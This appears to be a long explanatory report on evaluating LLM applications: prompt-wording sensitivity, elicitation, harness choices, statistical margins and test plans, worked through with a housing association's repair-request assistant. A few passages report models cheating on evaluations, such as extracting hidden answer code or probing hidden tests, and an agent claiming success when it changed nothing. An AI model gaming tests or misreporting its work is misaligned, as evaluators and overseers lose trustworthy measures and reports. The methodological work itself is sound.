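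Rewording a request has changed accuracy by tens of points mostly in models from 2023 and 2024, often when the scorer ranked the probabilities of permitted answers or searched for exact strings. Accuracy tends to change less in newer models when the task has a clear answer and the scorer can recognise it in different forms. Neither Sclar and colleagues nor Chatterjee and colleagues found that larger models were reliably less sensitive to wording. Sensitivity still varies enough among current agents that the builder has to measure it for the model it intends to use.

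For the association, the overall share of correct urgency labels will probably change little if the builder uses a capable model and defines each label clearly. Larger changes are more likely in the assistant's free-text advice, in politeness scores from a model judge, and in labels for borderline requests. The builder can control the wording of the system prompt, but not how tenants describe a leak. Two tenants with the same fault could get different priorities because one wrote "dripping" and the other "leaking", and the average accuracy would not reveal it. To find such cases, the builder needs to write several versions of the same request and compare their labels one by one.

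## Which prompts, settings and number of runs should an evaluation use?

A tester who tries ten wordings of an instruction gets ten scores for the same model. Which score matters depends on who will choose the wording when the model is in use. Suppose two models sort the association's repair requests by urgency, and the builder tries ten wordings of the instruction on each. The invented scores, in per cent, are listed from best to worst.

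| Model | Correct labels with each of ten wordings |
|---|---|
| A | 92, 90, 88, 86, 84, 80, 74, 66, 58, 52 |
| B | 84, 83, 83, 82, 82, 81, 81, 80, 79, 75 |

If the builder puts the instruction in the system prompt, it can use the best wording, so model A is the better choice. If the association instead gave its office staff a chat assistant and let them ask for a label in their own words, model B would be safer.

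### Best, average and low-end performance

As before, m(pᵢ, D) is the average score with prompt pᵢ on a set of test items D. Three quantities summarise the scores over many prompts:

best = maxᵢ m(pᵢ, D)

average = Σᵢ wᵢ × m(pᵢ, D)

low quantile = Q(q) = min{x : F(x) ≥ q}

Here wᵢ is the share of users who would write prompt pᵢ, and F(x) is the share of prompts that score x or less. Q(0.1) is the lowest x for which at least a tenth of the prompts score x or less. With ten prompts, it is the worst score.

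| Quantity | Model A | Model B | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 92% | 84% | Which model to use with a fixed prompt, or whether a model could help a determined person do harm |
| Average, equal weights | 77% | 81% | Which model to give people who write their own prompts |
| Q(0.1) | 52% | 75% | Whether the service is good enough for the people it serves worst |

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, recommend that builders of a particular application use the best score and that developers presenting a new model use the average. The two scores can differ widely. On a rhyming task, two small models of the time tied for first place with a best score of 74 per cent but averaged 17 and 15 per cent.

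For a platform, Mizrahi and colleagues propose multiplying the best score by 1 − (best − average), which penalises models that need a particular wording. Model A would get 0.78 and model B 0.81. This ranks B above A, but the combined score doesn't describe the performance any user would get, so a buyer learns more from seeing the best and average scores separately.

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses quantiles to represent the range of users. The median represents typical performance, the 95 per cent quantile what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5 per cent quantile what somebody unfamiliar with prompting might get. This interpretation holds only if the test prompts resemble the ones people write. A research team's hundred templates may all be clearer than a tenant's message, in which case even the lowest quantile would be too optimistic.

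A low quantile of scores across prompts can also hide serious failures, because each prompt's score is an average over items. With a prompt that gets 95 per cent of labels right, a model may still label a gas leak as routine. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from Rabanser and colleagues' research group, recommends reporting the worst outcomes and the severity of failures alongside the average.

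### Trying many prompts at a reasonable cost

Running 100 wordings on 500 items takes 50,000 replies. Polo and colleagues reduce the cost with item response theory, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They run a small share of the combinations, chosen so that every wording and every item appears about equally often. In its simplest form, their statistical model is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

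θᵢ measures how well wording i works, and βⱼ is the difficulty of item j. A computer estimates both from the replies it has, predicts the missing ones, calculates a score for each wording and reads the quantiles from those scores. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, this gave accurate quantiles for 100 templates at the cost of running two templates in full.

The simplest form assumes that a good wording helps with every item. It cannot represent a wording that improves answers about leaks but worsens answers about heating, so it is better suited to estimating quantiles than to finding the requests that are answered wrongly under a given wording.

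Somebody who wants only the best prompt can discard weak ones early. Mizrahi and colleagues ran about 175 wordings on ten items, the top 100 on ten more, and the top ten on the rest. They also found that removing faulty automatically generated paraphrases hardly changed how models ranked. This suggests that such paraphrases do little harm to comparisons between models, though one can still mislead a builder who is looking at a single request.

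### Elicitation, step by step

Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several techniques, such as prompts that break a task into parts, access to a command line, and generating several answers and choosing the best. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved results by about as much as training with five to twenty times the compute would.

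A weak attempt at elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. The best score also depends on who is trying to elicit it. AISI points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and computing resources, so an evaluator has to decide which of them the test should represent.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a procedure for elicitation in its guide to automated evaluation. Evaluators first state what the result is for, then divide the items into three sets that don't overlap. The last column applies this to 300 saved repair requests, a number that is also invented.

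| Set | Suggested size | Use | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | About 2 to 5 items | Trying things by hand and reading the replies | 4 |
| Tuning | 70–80% | Comparing prompts, tools and settings | 220 |
| Evaluation | 20–30% | The final result only | 76 |

The builder first uses the exploratory items to look for obvious faults, such as replies that stop halfway or needless refusals. Next, the builder changes the prompt or a setting, runs the tuning items, and records what changed, why, and how the results changed. An entry might read: "Added that a baby in the home makes a leak urgent, because five wrong labels involved babies; correct labels rose from 171 to 178 out of 220." The record should include changes that did not help, so that readers can judge how much tuning the builder did.

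The builder then fixes the configuration and runs it on the evaluation items, which nobody looked at during tuning. Without this separation, the best score would be too high even if all the wordings were equally good. If every reply had an 80 per cent chance of passing, the best of ten wordings tried on 100 requests each would score about 86 per cent on average. The same wording would average 80 per cent on fresh requests. The International Network calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

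Developers can exploit the same effect on public leaderboards. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites a finding that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, before the model's launch, and that only the top score became public. Messing estimates that, with a typical number of human votes, the best of 27 variants would gain about 10 rating points from noise alone. If one model judge with one prompt replaced the voters, the gain would be 41 points, enough to turn an even contest into a 56 per cent win rate. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would reduce the gain to 7 points.

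As the International Network acknowledges, the suggested percentages are only a starting point, because the absolute number of items matters more. With 76 requests and 80 per cent accuracy, the margin of error is about nine points either way. A builder choosing among a few wordings might prefer to tune on 100 requests and keep 196 for the final result. Messages about the same leak should also stay in the same set, because otherwise the evaluation set will include leaks already used in tuning.

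The final report should include the settings as well as the score. The International Network asks evaluators to justify the temperature and other sampling settings, and to state the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. More effort usually improves results but costs more. Evaluators should also state how many times they ran each item and how they combined the results.

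Elicitation also matters when measuring typical performance, but the configuration then has to match real use. If the association's application cannot search the web, the builder should not give the model a search tool during the test.

### The same prompt or the best prompt for each model?

A prompt that suits one model may not suit another, as Sclar and colleagues found with prompt formats. If a builder compares models using the same prompt for all of them, the results partly measure how well each model fits that prompt. Tuning a prompt for each model avoids this, but it can favour whichever model's prompt received the most work.

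The International Network says evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. It says prompts and settings should also be the same if the evaluation measures how models perform with a specific prompt, but may differ if it measures what each model can do.

The association will tune its system prompt for whichever model it buys, so it should compare tuned models. To keep the comparison reasonably fair, the builder could try up to ten wordings for each candidate and send each the same number of tuning requests. Reusing the current system prompt would take less work, but would probably favour the current model, because the builder wrote that prompt while reading that model's replies.

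The same conflict arises over the harness, the software that supplies a model's input, keeps its history and carries out its actions. Messing reanalysed results for 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The leaderboard's published margins of error clearly separated four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models, but they accounted only for variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. Once Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and harness, the margins overlapped for every pair.

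### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The best-known recent disagreement over harnesses concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that the official harness was lowering its models' scores. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters.

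OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing dropped messages with a summary (compaction). On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its argument is reasonable because it trains its models to work with these features and uses them in its own products.

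ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on unpublished games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives results for a Standard harness and a Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
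|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The headline scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent are the best in each harness and come from different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort in both, the scores differ by 36 points. Scores vary by 45 points across effort levels in the Standard harness and by about three in the other, so a tester who used only one harness would misjudge how much effort matters in the other.

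ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a like-for-like comparison between developers, and believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. But a common interface can affect models unequally. For example, discarding saved reasoning penalises models trained to rely on it more than models that were not. The Provider Adapter score is more useful to a builder who will use those features. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores, clearly labelled.

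Labels do not help if people ignore them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many accounts, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which GPT-5.6 Sol used, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still a very large improvement.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

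A score also depends on what the scorer counts as success. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

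| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model completes a task within the rules, but may underestimate its ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting it as success measures the model's ability to pass by any means. Excluding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative, which is why the interval is so wide.

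METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, but METR states that it did not change any conclusions as a result.

METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the prompt and the scoring rule are not independent choices. In July 2026, AISI also reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The International Network advises evaluators to cut off internet access where a task doesn't need it, isolate the test environment and search the records of each run for shortcuts.

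The association's assistant could easily exploit a careless scoring rule. If the scorer checks only for duplicate jobs, an assistant that never opens a job will get full marks.

### Accuracy on these items or on items like them

Even with the configuration and scoring rule fixed, an accuracy of 80 per cent can describe performance on the exact items in a test, or on all the items that could have been in it, of which the test contains a sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy.

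The margin of error depends on whether an evaluation measures benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 items and would pass the same 400 on every run. Its benchmark accuracy is 80 per cent with no margin of error, but its generalised accuracy is still uncertain because another 500 items might have been easier or harder. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

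Keller and colleagues estimate generalised accuracy with generalised linear mixed models. A simple version for one language model is:

log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)) = μ + bⱼ, where bⱼ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

Here pⱼ is the probability of passing item j, μ is the model's ability, and bⱼ is how easy the item is. The method is called "mixed" because μ is fixed while the bⱼ are random draws from a population of items. With μ = 2 and σ = 2, the language model would pass an item of average difficulty 88 per cent of the time, but its generalised accuracy would be about 78 per cent, because hard items lower accuracy more than easy items raise it.

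Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks. It gave similar accuracies to a plain average and narrower margins of error, but required more assumptions. It also separated variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. A group of models averaged about 83 per cent on two reasoning tasks, one using small tables of data and the other testing formal logic. Results differed more between questions on the table task than on the logic task, but changed less when models answered the same question again.

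Generalised accuracy covers only items similar to those in the test, so the association needs a sample of repair requests to estimate it for such requests.

### How many items and wordings?

Wordings can be a sample too. The standard error measures how far an estimate would typically be from the true value if somebody repeated the test with new samples. For N items and V wordings, leaving out interactions such as a wording that suits only some items, it is:

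standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N + s² / V)

Here p is the accuracy and s is the standard deviation of accuracy between wordings. With 500 items, 80 per cent accuracy and no variation between wordings, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. The results below assume that s is 5 points.

| Items | Wordings | Standard error | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 5.3 points | ±10.4 points |
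| 5,000 | 1 | 5.0 points | ±9.9 points |
| 500 | 10 | 2.4 points | ±4.7 points |

Testing ten times as many items barely reduces the standard error, because every item uses the same wording. Using ten wordings reduces it much more, and can be done without more model calls. If the builder runs each wording on a different 50 of the 500 items, the average score still has a standard error of 2.4 points, although the score for any one wording has a standard error of nearly six.

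These figures apply to the average over possible wordings. If the association has fixed its system prompt and wants to know only how that prompt performs, the variation between system prompts is irrelevant and the standard error is 1.8 points. Tenants still write in different ways, but a representative sample of their messages already includes that variation.

Messing uses a longer formula that includes judges, repeated runs and interactions. In a simulation with Chatbot Arena data, the usual 95 per cent interval, based on one judge and one prompt, contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78 per cent of the time when there were 2,000 comparisons. Adding comparisons narrowed the interval but did not centre it on that average.

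Wording was not always the largest source of variation. On MMLU, four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9 and 85.3 per cent, so adding questions was more useful than adding wordings. A fifth wording did not tell models to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off. Messing excluded this wording, but counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7 to 70 per cent. The measured effect of wording can therefore depend heavily on which wordings a tester accepts as equivalent.

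On a set of safety ratings, the choice of judge accounted for 44 per cent of the variance and the prompt's wording for less than half a per cent. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each halved the standard error at nine times the cost. Adding more prompts and eight repeats reduced it by only a further 5 per cent, at 120 times the original cost. This demonstration used only 141 responses and three judges, so its percentages may not hold elsewhere. Messing recommends a small pilot to find the main source of variation in each case. The association might need more judges for politeness but more requests for urgency labels.

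### How many runs?

Repeating an item helps only if the model's result on it varies between runs. In the example with 500 items and a fixed prompt, if the model always passes or always fails any given item, five runs leave the standard error for generalised accuracy at 1.8 points. If every reply instead has an 80 per cent chance of passing, regardless of the item, five runs reduce it to 0.8 points. Using 2,500 different items would reduce it to 0.8 points in both cases with the same number of replies, so new items are the better choice if they are available.

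Repeated runs also show whether failures are predictable. Princeton University recommends several runs per task. The two models just described are both 80 per cent accurate, but their results over five runs look very different.

| Model | Passes at least once in five | Passes all five |
|---|---|---|
| Always passes the same 80% of items | 80% | 80% |
| Has an 80% chance on every reply | 99.97% | 33% |

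If the same requests always fail, the builder can identify them and send them to staff, but a list of difficult requests will not help if the failures are random.

Pass@k is the share of items that a model passes at least once in k attempts. It is a suitable measure when the user is a programmer who can run tests and keep the version that works, or an attacker who needs only one success. It would overstate how well the repair-request assistant works, because a tenant gets one reply and cannot tell whether the label is right.

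For reports of gas, the builder should therefore require every run to pass. Five runs may still be too few. If the assistant mislabels a particular message one time in ten, it will pass all five runs 59 per cent of the time. With twenty runs, that falls to 12 per cent.

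## What must the tests of one application cover?

The association has to write its own test plan. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft method for writing one. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation builds its own assessment from "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to what it wants to measure. Marks (2026) names the method's four stages for compliance staff in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*.

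| Stage | What the association might do |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organise | Decide what it needs to know, such as whether tenants in danger reach a person quickly |
| Define and construct | Choose the measures, then write the test requests and scorers |
| Apply and measure | Run the tests and record the results |
| Synthesise and interrogate | Work out which decisions the results support, and what nobody tested |

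Marks, a risk consultant, approves of having no standard list of tests. In his experience, organisations can become very good at completing assessments without assessing the right risk. Without a standard list, the association also has to decide how many gas reports to test and how many failures to accept. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026, so the final version may differ.

### Collecting the requirements

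The builder can start by turning each line of the system prompt into something a scorer can check. Requirements that the prompt leaves out have to come from surveyors, contractors, tenants' complaints and a checklist of exceptions. Each requirement needs at least one test and a note of how much harm a failure would do.

Software can do part of this work for the stated requirements. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to derive tests from a prompt. One of its example prompts gives a model a sentence and a word from it, and asks for only the word's part-of-speech tag. The right-hand column below applies the same steps to the association.

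| Step | Part-of-speech prompt | Repair-request assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Describe valid input | A sentence and a single word from it | A message from a tenant |
| Extract rules for the output | Return only the tag | Give one of three urgency labels |
| Invert each rule | Return the tag and its full name | Give two labels |
| Write valid inputs for each rule and its inverse | A sentence with "play", which can be a noun or a verb | "Kitchen tap drips, also there's a smell of gas" |
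| Run the tests and judge the outputs | Does the output comply with the prompt? | Does the reply comply with the prompt? |

The inverse rules lead to harder tests because they describe the mistake that the test should provoke. For example, a message in which a tenant reports both a dripping tap and a smell of gas might well get two labels.

Sharma and colleagues tried PromptPex on 22 prompts and four open-weight models, of which OpenAI's gpt-oss was the most capable. For comparison, they had GPT-5 write tests from detailed instructions on good testing, but without the extracted rules. PromptPex's tests produced a higher rate of non-compliant outputs than GPT-5's on all four models, and the difference was particularly clear on gpt-oss. Tests based on inverse rules produced more non-compliance than tests based on the rules themselves.

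These results support extracting rules before writing tests, with some reservations. Each test ran only once per model, at temperature 1. A language model judged the outputs, so any false alarms it raised counted as successes for the tool. The judging model was given the prompt and the output but not the input, so it could check whether the output followed the prompt but not whether it was correct. For example, it would accept the label "routine" for a gas leak, because "routine" is one of the permitted labels.

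On average, 89 per cent of the extracted rules were present in the prompt. The others can still be useful. For a prompt that sorts news articles, the tool added a rule against writing anything except the category name, which the prompt had not specified. A builder can treat such additions as a list of possible gaps in the prompt, although a model cannot supply the association's own definition of an emergency.

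The generated tests need checking too. Sharma and colleagues report that another model judge rated nearly all of them valid. But in one passage they class made-up words as invalid input for the part-of-speech prompt, and in another they praise a test that uses the made-up word "shenative". PromptPex also cannot handle multi-turn conversations or generate records for a prompt that relies on retrieved data, and the association's assistant needs tests of both.

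### The operational profile

An operational profile lists the kinds of request an application receives in use and the share of each. The builder can estimate one by sorting a random sample of past messages by kind. Suppose the association expects 60 requests a day and that 1,000 past messages give the shares below. All the numbers in this plan are invented.

| Kind of request | Share | Number in a random sample of 400 | Total in the test plan |
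|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repair, clearly described | 54% | 216 | 216 |
| Repair with details missing or wrong | 20% | 80 | 80 |
| Question about an existing job | 12% | 48 | 100 |
| Outside the assistant's task | 8% | 32 | 100 |
| Water near electrical fittings | 5% | 20 | 300 |
| Smell of gas | 1% | 4 | 300 |
| Total | 100% | 400 | 1,096 |

A random sample shows roughly how often tenants would get a bad reply, but it contains too few of the rare requests that matter most. The plan therefore adds extra tests for some kinds of request. The builder should calculate the overall pass rate from the random sample alone, because gas reports make up 27 per cent of the full plan but only 1 per cent of real requests.

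The shares are estimates. Ten gas reports in 1,000 messages are compatible with a true share of about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. Messages from July will contain few heating complaints, and written messages leave out tenants who used to telephone. People may also write differently once they know that software will answer, which the builder can discover only after launch or in tests with real users.

### When to ask, decline or hand over

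For many requests, simply booking a repair is not the best reply, so the plan has to state what the assistant should do in each case. Otherwise, the scorers will have no standard to apply.

| Case | Example | What a passing reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the task | A request for help with a job application | Declines briefly and explains what the assistant is for |
| Reserved for staff | "why has my rent gone up" | Refers the tenant to staff and gives no figures |
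| Incomplete | "its leaking again" | Asks which room, and whether water is near anything electrical |
| Mistaken | The tenant says the boiler was repaired on Monday, but the database shows no visit | Mentions the discrepancy and leaves the job open |
| Dangerous | "smell of gas in kitchen" | Gives safety instructions and hands over at once, without asking for details first |

Each of these cases needs a counterpart in which the same behaviour would be wrong. If the tests include only messages with missing details, an assistant that answers every message with a question will pass them all. A tenant who has already named the room and said the light is dry should get a booking. The message "my gas bill is too high" contains the word "gas" but is not an emergency.

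Messages in other languages should come from tenants where possible, because a translated English message is likely to be tidier than one written in a hurry by someone who leaves out the Polish accent marks. The requirements stay the same, but the association needs somebody who reads Polish to check the scorers, particularly for safety advice.

Long conversations need their own tests because a model may lose track of an instruction or a correction. In one test, a tenant reports a leak in the bathroom, asks about an old repair job, and on the sixth turn says that the leak is in the kitchen. To pass, the assistant must change the job already open for the leak rather than open another. The builder should count the whole conversation as one test, since one misunderstanding can spoil several replies.

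If the tenant's lines follow a fixed script, the next line may make no sense after an unexpected reply. A colleague or a second language model can play the tenant instead, which makes the conversation more natural but harder to repeat.

### Choosing combinations

No test plan can cover every message. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones to test. Testers of conventional software can at least measure which lines of code their tests have run. Sharma and colleagues point out that prompts have no such measure of coverage, because it is hard to determine which part of a prompt an input exercises.

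Combinatorial testing provides more modest coverage. The tester chooses a few factors that may affect the result, lists values for each, and selects a small set of tests that includes every pair of values from different factors. The association's five factors, with four values each, give 4⁵, or 1,024, possible combinations, but 16 tests are enough to include every pair.

| Fault | Language | Household | Earlier job | Message |
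|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | English | Not mentioned | None | Complete |
| Leak | Polish | Baby | Completed | Adds a rent question |
| Leak | Arabic | Person over 80 | Cancelled | Incomplete |
| Leak | Bengali | Wheelchair user | Open | Mistaken |
| No heating | English | Baby | Open | Incomplete |
| No heating | Polish | Not mentioned | Cancelled | Mistaken |
| No heating | Arabic | Wheelchair user | Completed | Complete |
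| No heating | Bengali | Person over 80 | None | Adds a rent question |
| Sparking socket | English | Person over 80 | Completed | Mistaken |
| Sparking socket | Polish | Wheelchair user | None | Incomplete |
| Sparking socket | Arabic | Not mentioned | Open | Adds a rent question |
| Sparking socket | Bengali | Baby | Cancelled | Complete |
| Broken lock | English | Wheelchair user | Cancelled | Adds a rent question |
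| Broken lock | Polish | Person over 80 | Open | Complete |
| Broken lock | Arabic | Baby | None | Mistaken |
| Broken lock | Bengali | Not mentioned | Completed | Incomplete |

Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, making 160 in all. Each test contains ten of these combinations, so 16 tests are just enough to cover all 160 if no combination repeats. Sixteen tests chosen at random would cover only about 64 per cent of them on average.

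The 16 tests cover only a quarter of the combinations of three values. Suppose the assistant opens a duplicate job only when somebody reports a leak in Polish and the database already contains an open job. The table's only Polish message about a leak concerns a home with a completed job, so the tests would miss the fault. Covering every combination of three values takes 64 tests, and some failures may occur only when four or five values coincide.

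A model may also fail on a pair of values only some of the time, whereas a fault in conventional software normally appears whenever the two values that trigger it occur together. If the model fails in one reply out of ten, a single test will miss the failure 90 per cent of the time. If the builder writes ten different messages for each row, the chance of seeing at least one failure rises to 65 per cent, but this requires 160 tests.

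The method also does not cover factors the builder did not list, such as an attached photograph. When a test fails, the builder has to vary one value at a time to find the cause. The combinations therefore work best as an addition to the random sample, which includes odd messages that nobody would have thought of.

### Scorers that check what happened

A scorer that reads only the assistant's reply may accept a false claim. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues encountered this problem while developing a method for profiling models by application at the software company EPAM Systems. Their paper, *Beyond Leaderboards* (October 2026), describes eight steps. A team defines the application's data and measures, connects it to the test software, plans the runs and carries them out. It then inspects failures, compares results, chooses a model and publishes the profile, which it continues to monitor.

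The profile contains many measurements of a model, each with the conditions that produced it, and leaves anything unmeasured blank. Grynets and colleagues also grade the evidence for each verdict. The examples in this table adapt their levels of evidence to an assistant that tells a tenant it has booked a plumber.

| Level | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own report | The assistant's statement that it has made the booking |
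| 1 | A check of the output's form | The booking has a permitted label |
| 2 | Running the output in its intended environment | The job appears in the repairs database |
| 3 | Comparison with a reference | The job matches the one a surveyor would have opened |
| 4 | Comparison with the real system's behaviour | The plumber finds the fault that the job describes |

The levels can make a large difference. One of the company's applications converts database code from Oracle's software to PostgreSQL, a free alternative. Of 216 pieces of code that the team compared with a real Oracle database, 108 were demonstrably correct, counting any that failed in exactly the way the original did. Another application is an agent that handles office tasks. Depending on the configuration, it reported success at the end of between 0 and 55 per cent of the runs in which it changed nothing.

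For the association, a program can check the database after each test and compare the job recorded there with the assistant's reply. A surveyor should set the correct urgency label before seeing the assistant's. Model judges can be inconsistent. Grynets and colleagues used one that changed its verdict on 16.2 per cent of repeated items, even at temperature zero.

They also check each overall measure against a "null agent", which does no useful work. If the null agent scores well, the measure is faulty. The association's plan would fail this check if the builder only counted passes. Of its 1,096 tests, 600 concern gas or water near electrical fittings, so an assistant that sent every tenant both safety warnings and handed every message to staff could pass more than half of the tests. Reporting results separately for each kind of request would reveal the problem.

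When a test fails, Grynets and colleagues check the test equipment for faults before attributing the failure to the system. If the connection broke, they record the run as inconclusive. This avoids treating a broken connection as a fault in the model, but the association should also count such runs separately, because a tenant who gets no reply has a problem whatever the cause.

The paper's measurements are preliminary, and some comparisons used small samples or single runs. The measurements come from one company's applications, so the percentages do not predict failure rates elsewhere. The checks are easy to adopt without the company's software.

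### No failures in 300 runs

Suppose the assistant marks all 300 gas reports in the plan as emergencies. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If p is the failure rate and the n runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

For 300 runs, the bound is about 1 per cent, so a service that handled 10,000 such requests a day could still fail about 100 times a day.

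| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures a day at that rate, with 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The actual failure rate may be far lower than the bound. The bound applies only to requests like those in the test. The random sample of 400 contains four gas reports, and passing all four still leaves an upper bound of 53 per cent on the failure rate for gas reports, however well the assistant handled the other 396 messages.

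The test cases also need to be independent. If the builder wrote 30 gas reports and ran each ten times, the bound of 1 per cent would apply to the average over those 30 messages. The builder would still know little about how the application responds to a tenant who describes the smell differently from all 30.

### Setting pass marks

The builder should set the pass marks before running the tests, with stricter limits for more harmful failures. With each mark in this table, an assistant whose failure rate is at the limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing.

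| Severity | Example of a failure | Highest acceptable rate | Tests | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to life | Marking a smell of gas as routine | 1% | 300 gas reports | 0 |
| Serious delay | Marking a heating failure as routine in a home with a baby | 5% | Random sample of 400 | 12 |
| Inconvenience | Sending a curt or rambling reply | 10% | Random sample of 400 | 29 |

A strict pass mark will also reject some good assistants. An assistant that fails on one gas report in a thousand would have a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 300 runs. If the builder then corrects the prompt, the final test has to use new messages.

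Even a 1 per cent error rate may be too high for gas reports. At 60 requests a day, the association would receive about 220 gas reports a year and could mishandle two of them. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 test runs without an error, and it would be difficult to find that many realistic gas reports. It would be easier to add a program that sends every message containing the word "gas" to staff, whatever the model's output. The program would miss "rotten eggs smell by the cooker", which the model may handle correctly, so the builder should test the two together.

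### When to test again

The same change can help one application and harm another. Grynets and colleagues rewrote the instructions for a task that sorts requests by intent. The new instructions raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 points on another and had no effect on a third.

They have rules for what to repeat after each kind of change. A new model needs its own runs, and a new prompt has to run alongside the old one, with the same data and scorers. Results from before and after an upgrade to the scoring software are not comparable. The rules don't cover a change in the users, which the association would have to treat as a change in the test data. The rules might look like this when adapted to the assistant.

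| Change | What to run |
|---|---|
| New model version or hosting provider | The full plan, including requirements that the prompt does not state |
| Edited system prompt | The full plan with the old and new prompts |
| New tool, or a change to the database search | All tests that use the database, the danger tests and the long conversations |
| New scorer, or a new prompt for a model judge | Saved replies, scored with both the old and new versions |
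| New group of tenants, language or season | A fresh random sample, with new tests for anything the old plan lacks |
| No known change | The small weekly set, then the full plan if its results move |

A change of model deserves the fullest retest, partly because a new version may handle unstated requirements differently. Grynets and colleagues studied an office-task agent that made an average of 0.5 to 1.8 changes per run depending on the model, but only 0.4 to 0.7 depending on the software framework that ran the model. They caution that the experiment does not establish which of the two matters more in general.

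Running all 1,096 tests after every small edit, such as a corrected comma, would be tedious, and a builder who has to do so may stop making small edits. A reasonable compromise is to run the danger tests and a few dozen others after each small edit, and the full plan before the edited prompt reaches tenants. One full run can then cover several small edits.

Changes in the users are the easiest to miss, because they happen without anyone editing a file. Each month, the builder can sort a fresh sample of messages by type and compare each type's share with the operational profile. If the association takes over a block of flats with a shared boiler, one breakdown may bring forty messages in an hour, and the old plan has no test for whether the assistant opens forty jobs for the same fault.

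## Do test results predict what people get when they use the model?

The repair-request assistant could pass every test in its plan and still serve tenants worse than the results suggest. A test may measure something other than its name indicates, or it may measure the right thing under conditions that tenants never encounter.

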